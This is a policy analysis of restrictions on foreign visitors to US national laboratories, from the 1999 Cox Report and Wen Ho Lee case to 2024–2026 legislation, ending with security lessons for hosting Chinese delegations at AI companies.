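A spy scandal, rather than the audits, closed the laboratories to visitors. On 25 May 1999, a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a declassified report. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats had unanimously approved the full version, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads, including the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. It judged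 that the theft had saved China years of effort (House Select Committee, 1999).

The committee listed three sources: espionage, unclassified publications and China's extensive contacts with laboratory scientists. Cox had said in April that the thefts relied on a network of agents and other visitors, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Spying by China Ongoing in U.S., Panel Chief Says*.

The Cox committee's evidence on nuclear secrets was weaker than the tone of its report suggested. Its staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998, and members heard testimony on it at two hearings before the committee finished its work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, thought it "a reach" to say that China's design information now matched America's, according to the Congressional Research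 Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

Suspicion over the W-88 fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan. Lee was an American citizen and an employee, so the rules for foreign visitors did not apply to him. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, and prosecutors charged him that December with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but never with giving any of it to China.

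In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and the government dropped the other 58 (O'Sullivan, 2000, *Wen Ho Lee Released*). He had spent about nine months in jail. The judge apologised to him and said that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation" (ABC News, *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*). FBI Director Louis Freeh defended the plea as the best way to learn what had happened to the files Lee had copied (*Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*). Lee had broken the rules on classified data, but the case did not show how China learned about the W-88.

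### The moratorium

Long before the case ended, Congress passed a law barring citizens of sensitive countries from visiting the three laboratories unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. The ban began in November 1999 and ended on 12 October 2000, after the heads of the FBI, the CIA and the department's counterintelligence office certified that the visitor programme met new security requirements. The Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000) reported that the ban had disrupted normal contact between American scientists and their foreign counterparts.

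Some of the damage came before the ban. In February 1999 Los Alamos chose five foreigners for its most prestigious research fellowships. Three of them, from Russia, China and India, refused. The top two candidates were among the three, and they told their sponsors that they refused because of the atmosphere at the laboratory. Wilhelmy added that some senior scientists had stopped recruiting foreigners because they could not promise them a future.

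The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* reported that by December one Los Alamos physicist had lost a foreign colleague, withdrawn a job offer after recruiting the candidate for almost a year, and had a project with Russian scientists postponed indefinitely. It also reported that a Chinese-American scientist had retired early and given up classified work. The Energy Department set up a task force against racial profiling, but some Asian-American staff thought problems remained.

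These accounts come mostly from people who opposed the restrictions, and nobody seems to have measured how much research the laboratories lost. But a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, later reached a similar view. *Science and Security at Risk*, Hamre's article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the department applied its new rules far too broadly, including at laboratories that did no classified work. The commission wanted strong protection for a few sensitive areas instead of weak protection everywhere.

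### Visitors and employees

The best-known cases mostly involve people who worked at the laboratories.

| Case | Connection to the laboratories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, 1940s | Long wartime posting with the British team | Gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union |
| Peter Lee, 1985 | Employee and naturalised citizen | Gave China data on laser research |
| Wen Ho Lee, 1999 | Employee and naturalised citizen | One count of mishandling data |
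| Missing hard drives, 2000 | Classified area at Los Alamos | Drives reappeared in an area that investigators had already searched twice |
| Suspected agents, 1994–96 | 13 unchecked visitors | No confirmed loss |

The National Academies knew of no recent study that had traced a loss of classified information to foreign visitors or employees. At Los Alamos, only cleared staff had routine access to secrets, so a visitor could usually get them only if a cleared American handed them over or was careless. The National Academies therefore saw no justification for singling out people by nationality or ethnic background.

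This record is less reassuring than it seems, because the laboratories had checked few visitors and collected few reports on them, and so could easily have missed a loss. The National Academies' committee had not seen the classified assessments either. Counterintelligence officials told GAO about recent cases of possible theft that prominently involved foreigners at the laboratories, but kept the details secret. These cases concerned "sensitive" information, which need not be classified, so both accounts could be correct. Employees had also accidentally revealed classified information to foreign visitors at supposedly unclassified workshops.

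Counterintelligence officials worry not only about what a guest carries out on the day, but also that even a brief visit can show a foreign service which projects exist and who works on them. Repeated contact can then grow into a friendship that the service exploits years later. Energy Department studies in 1984 and 1985 concluded that observers could work out some facts about classified programmes from unclassified activity.

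Long placements also create the risk that people take their skills home. In 2022 Strider Technologies, an American company that gathers intelligence from public sources, reported that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Some went on to do military research, including on hypersonic missiles and quieter submarines. Only 15 had been permanent staff, so most had presumably come on temporary placements. Taking a job in China was not in itself illegal, and a background check on arrival would have done little to guard against a career decision made years later.

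### The law and the numbers in 2026

Congress has since returned to banning visitors by nationality. A defence act passed in December 2024 closed the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories to citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from April 2025 (Ambrose 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). The current version, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* (U.S. Code), dates from December 2025 and also covers weapons factories and some naval reactor sites.

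The energy secretary can waive the ban by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days ahead, that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified data. The secretary must first consult other agencies, and the background check must have found no "previously unreported affiliation" with a military or intelligence service. A declared affiliation would therefore not automatically rule out a waiver. The ban does not apply to American permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors, or people taking part in non-proliferation and counterterrorism exchanges under legally binding agreements.

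The department's other laboratories remain open to Chinese citizens. According to a letter published by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026), the department counted about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long assignments and 2,100 employees across all 17 laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year. It also recorded more than 5,000 instances in which Chinese nationals used research facilities, in person or remotely. A visitor count alone would miss many of these contacts.

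In their letter, Lee and Senator Tom Cotton argued that Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services on demand. If so, a clean background check would mean very little, because a scientist with no intelligence connections could be recruited after returning home. But a legal obligation to help does not show how often the services ask, or whether a particular visitor knows anything they want.

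In January 2026, Cotton, Lee and nine other senators asked the Department of Energy to exclude Chinese nationals from all its laboratories. They were particularly concerned about the Genesis Mission, a programme to build a shared AI and supercomputing platform for research (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). In August, Representative Pat Harrigan introduced the GATE Act, which would close all 17 laboratories to citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It would also revoke existing approvals, though officials could grant waivers (Washington Free Beacon, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026). AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists only one action on the bill, its introduction on 13 August.

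### Lessons for an AI visit

The national laboratories might otherwise be a convenient place for American and Chinese experts to meet about AI, because the government owns them and needs no company's consent. A Chinese delegation would now need a waiver to go beyond the public areas of the three weapons laboratories. The ban does not cover AI companies' offices, where deemed-export rules are the more immediate obstacle.

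The main risk of a two-day visit is careless talk, so the host company should brief its engineers beforehand and ask them afterwards what the guests wanted to know. It should also ask them to report any later contact from the guests, which may come months after the visit. Someone who stays for months has time to learn methods and form friendships, so the company would need to vet that person much more thoroughly and limit where they could work next. Outside evaluators with badges at AI companies are more like these long-term visitors.

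Vetting also has to cover what people will discuss. A file search on an official Chinese delegation would mostly confirm that its members work for or advise their government, which everyone already knew. The company would learn more by having an expert check the agenda for sensitive subjects. This expert should not be the host. At the weapons laboratories, hosts often treated a subject as harmless because some of the work on it was already public, and the administrators who approved their requests lacked the technical knowledge to disagree. In August 1996 Livermore assigned this review to an official with weapons experience, who found some visits that needed extra precautions.

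Good vetting may not protect a visitor programme from a scandal elsewhere. The 1999 moratorium on foreign visitors was a response to suspicions about an American employee, and it interrupted work with Russian scientists who had nothing to do with the case. A single theft by an AI company's employee could end an exchange with China in the same way. Two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand what would justify suspending visits and who would decide when to resume them. They could also put the exchange into a binding agreement, though the visits would then no longer be purely voluntary. Congress exempted inspections and some exchanges under such agreements from its latest ban.
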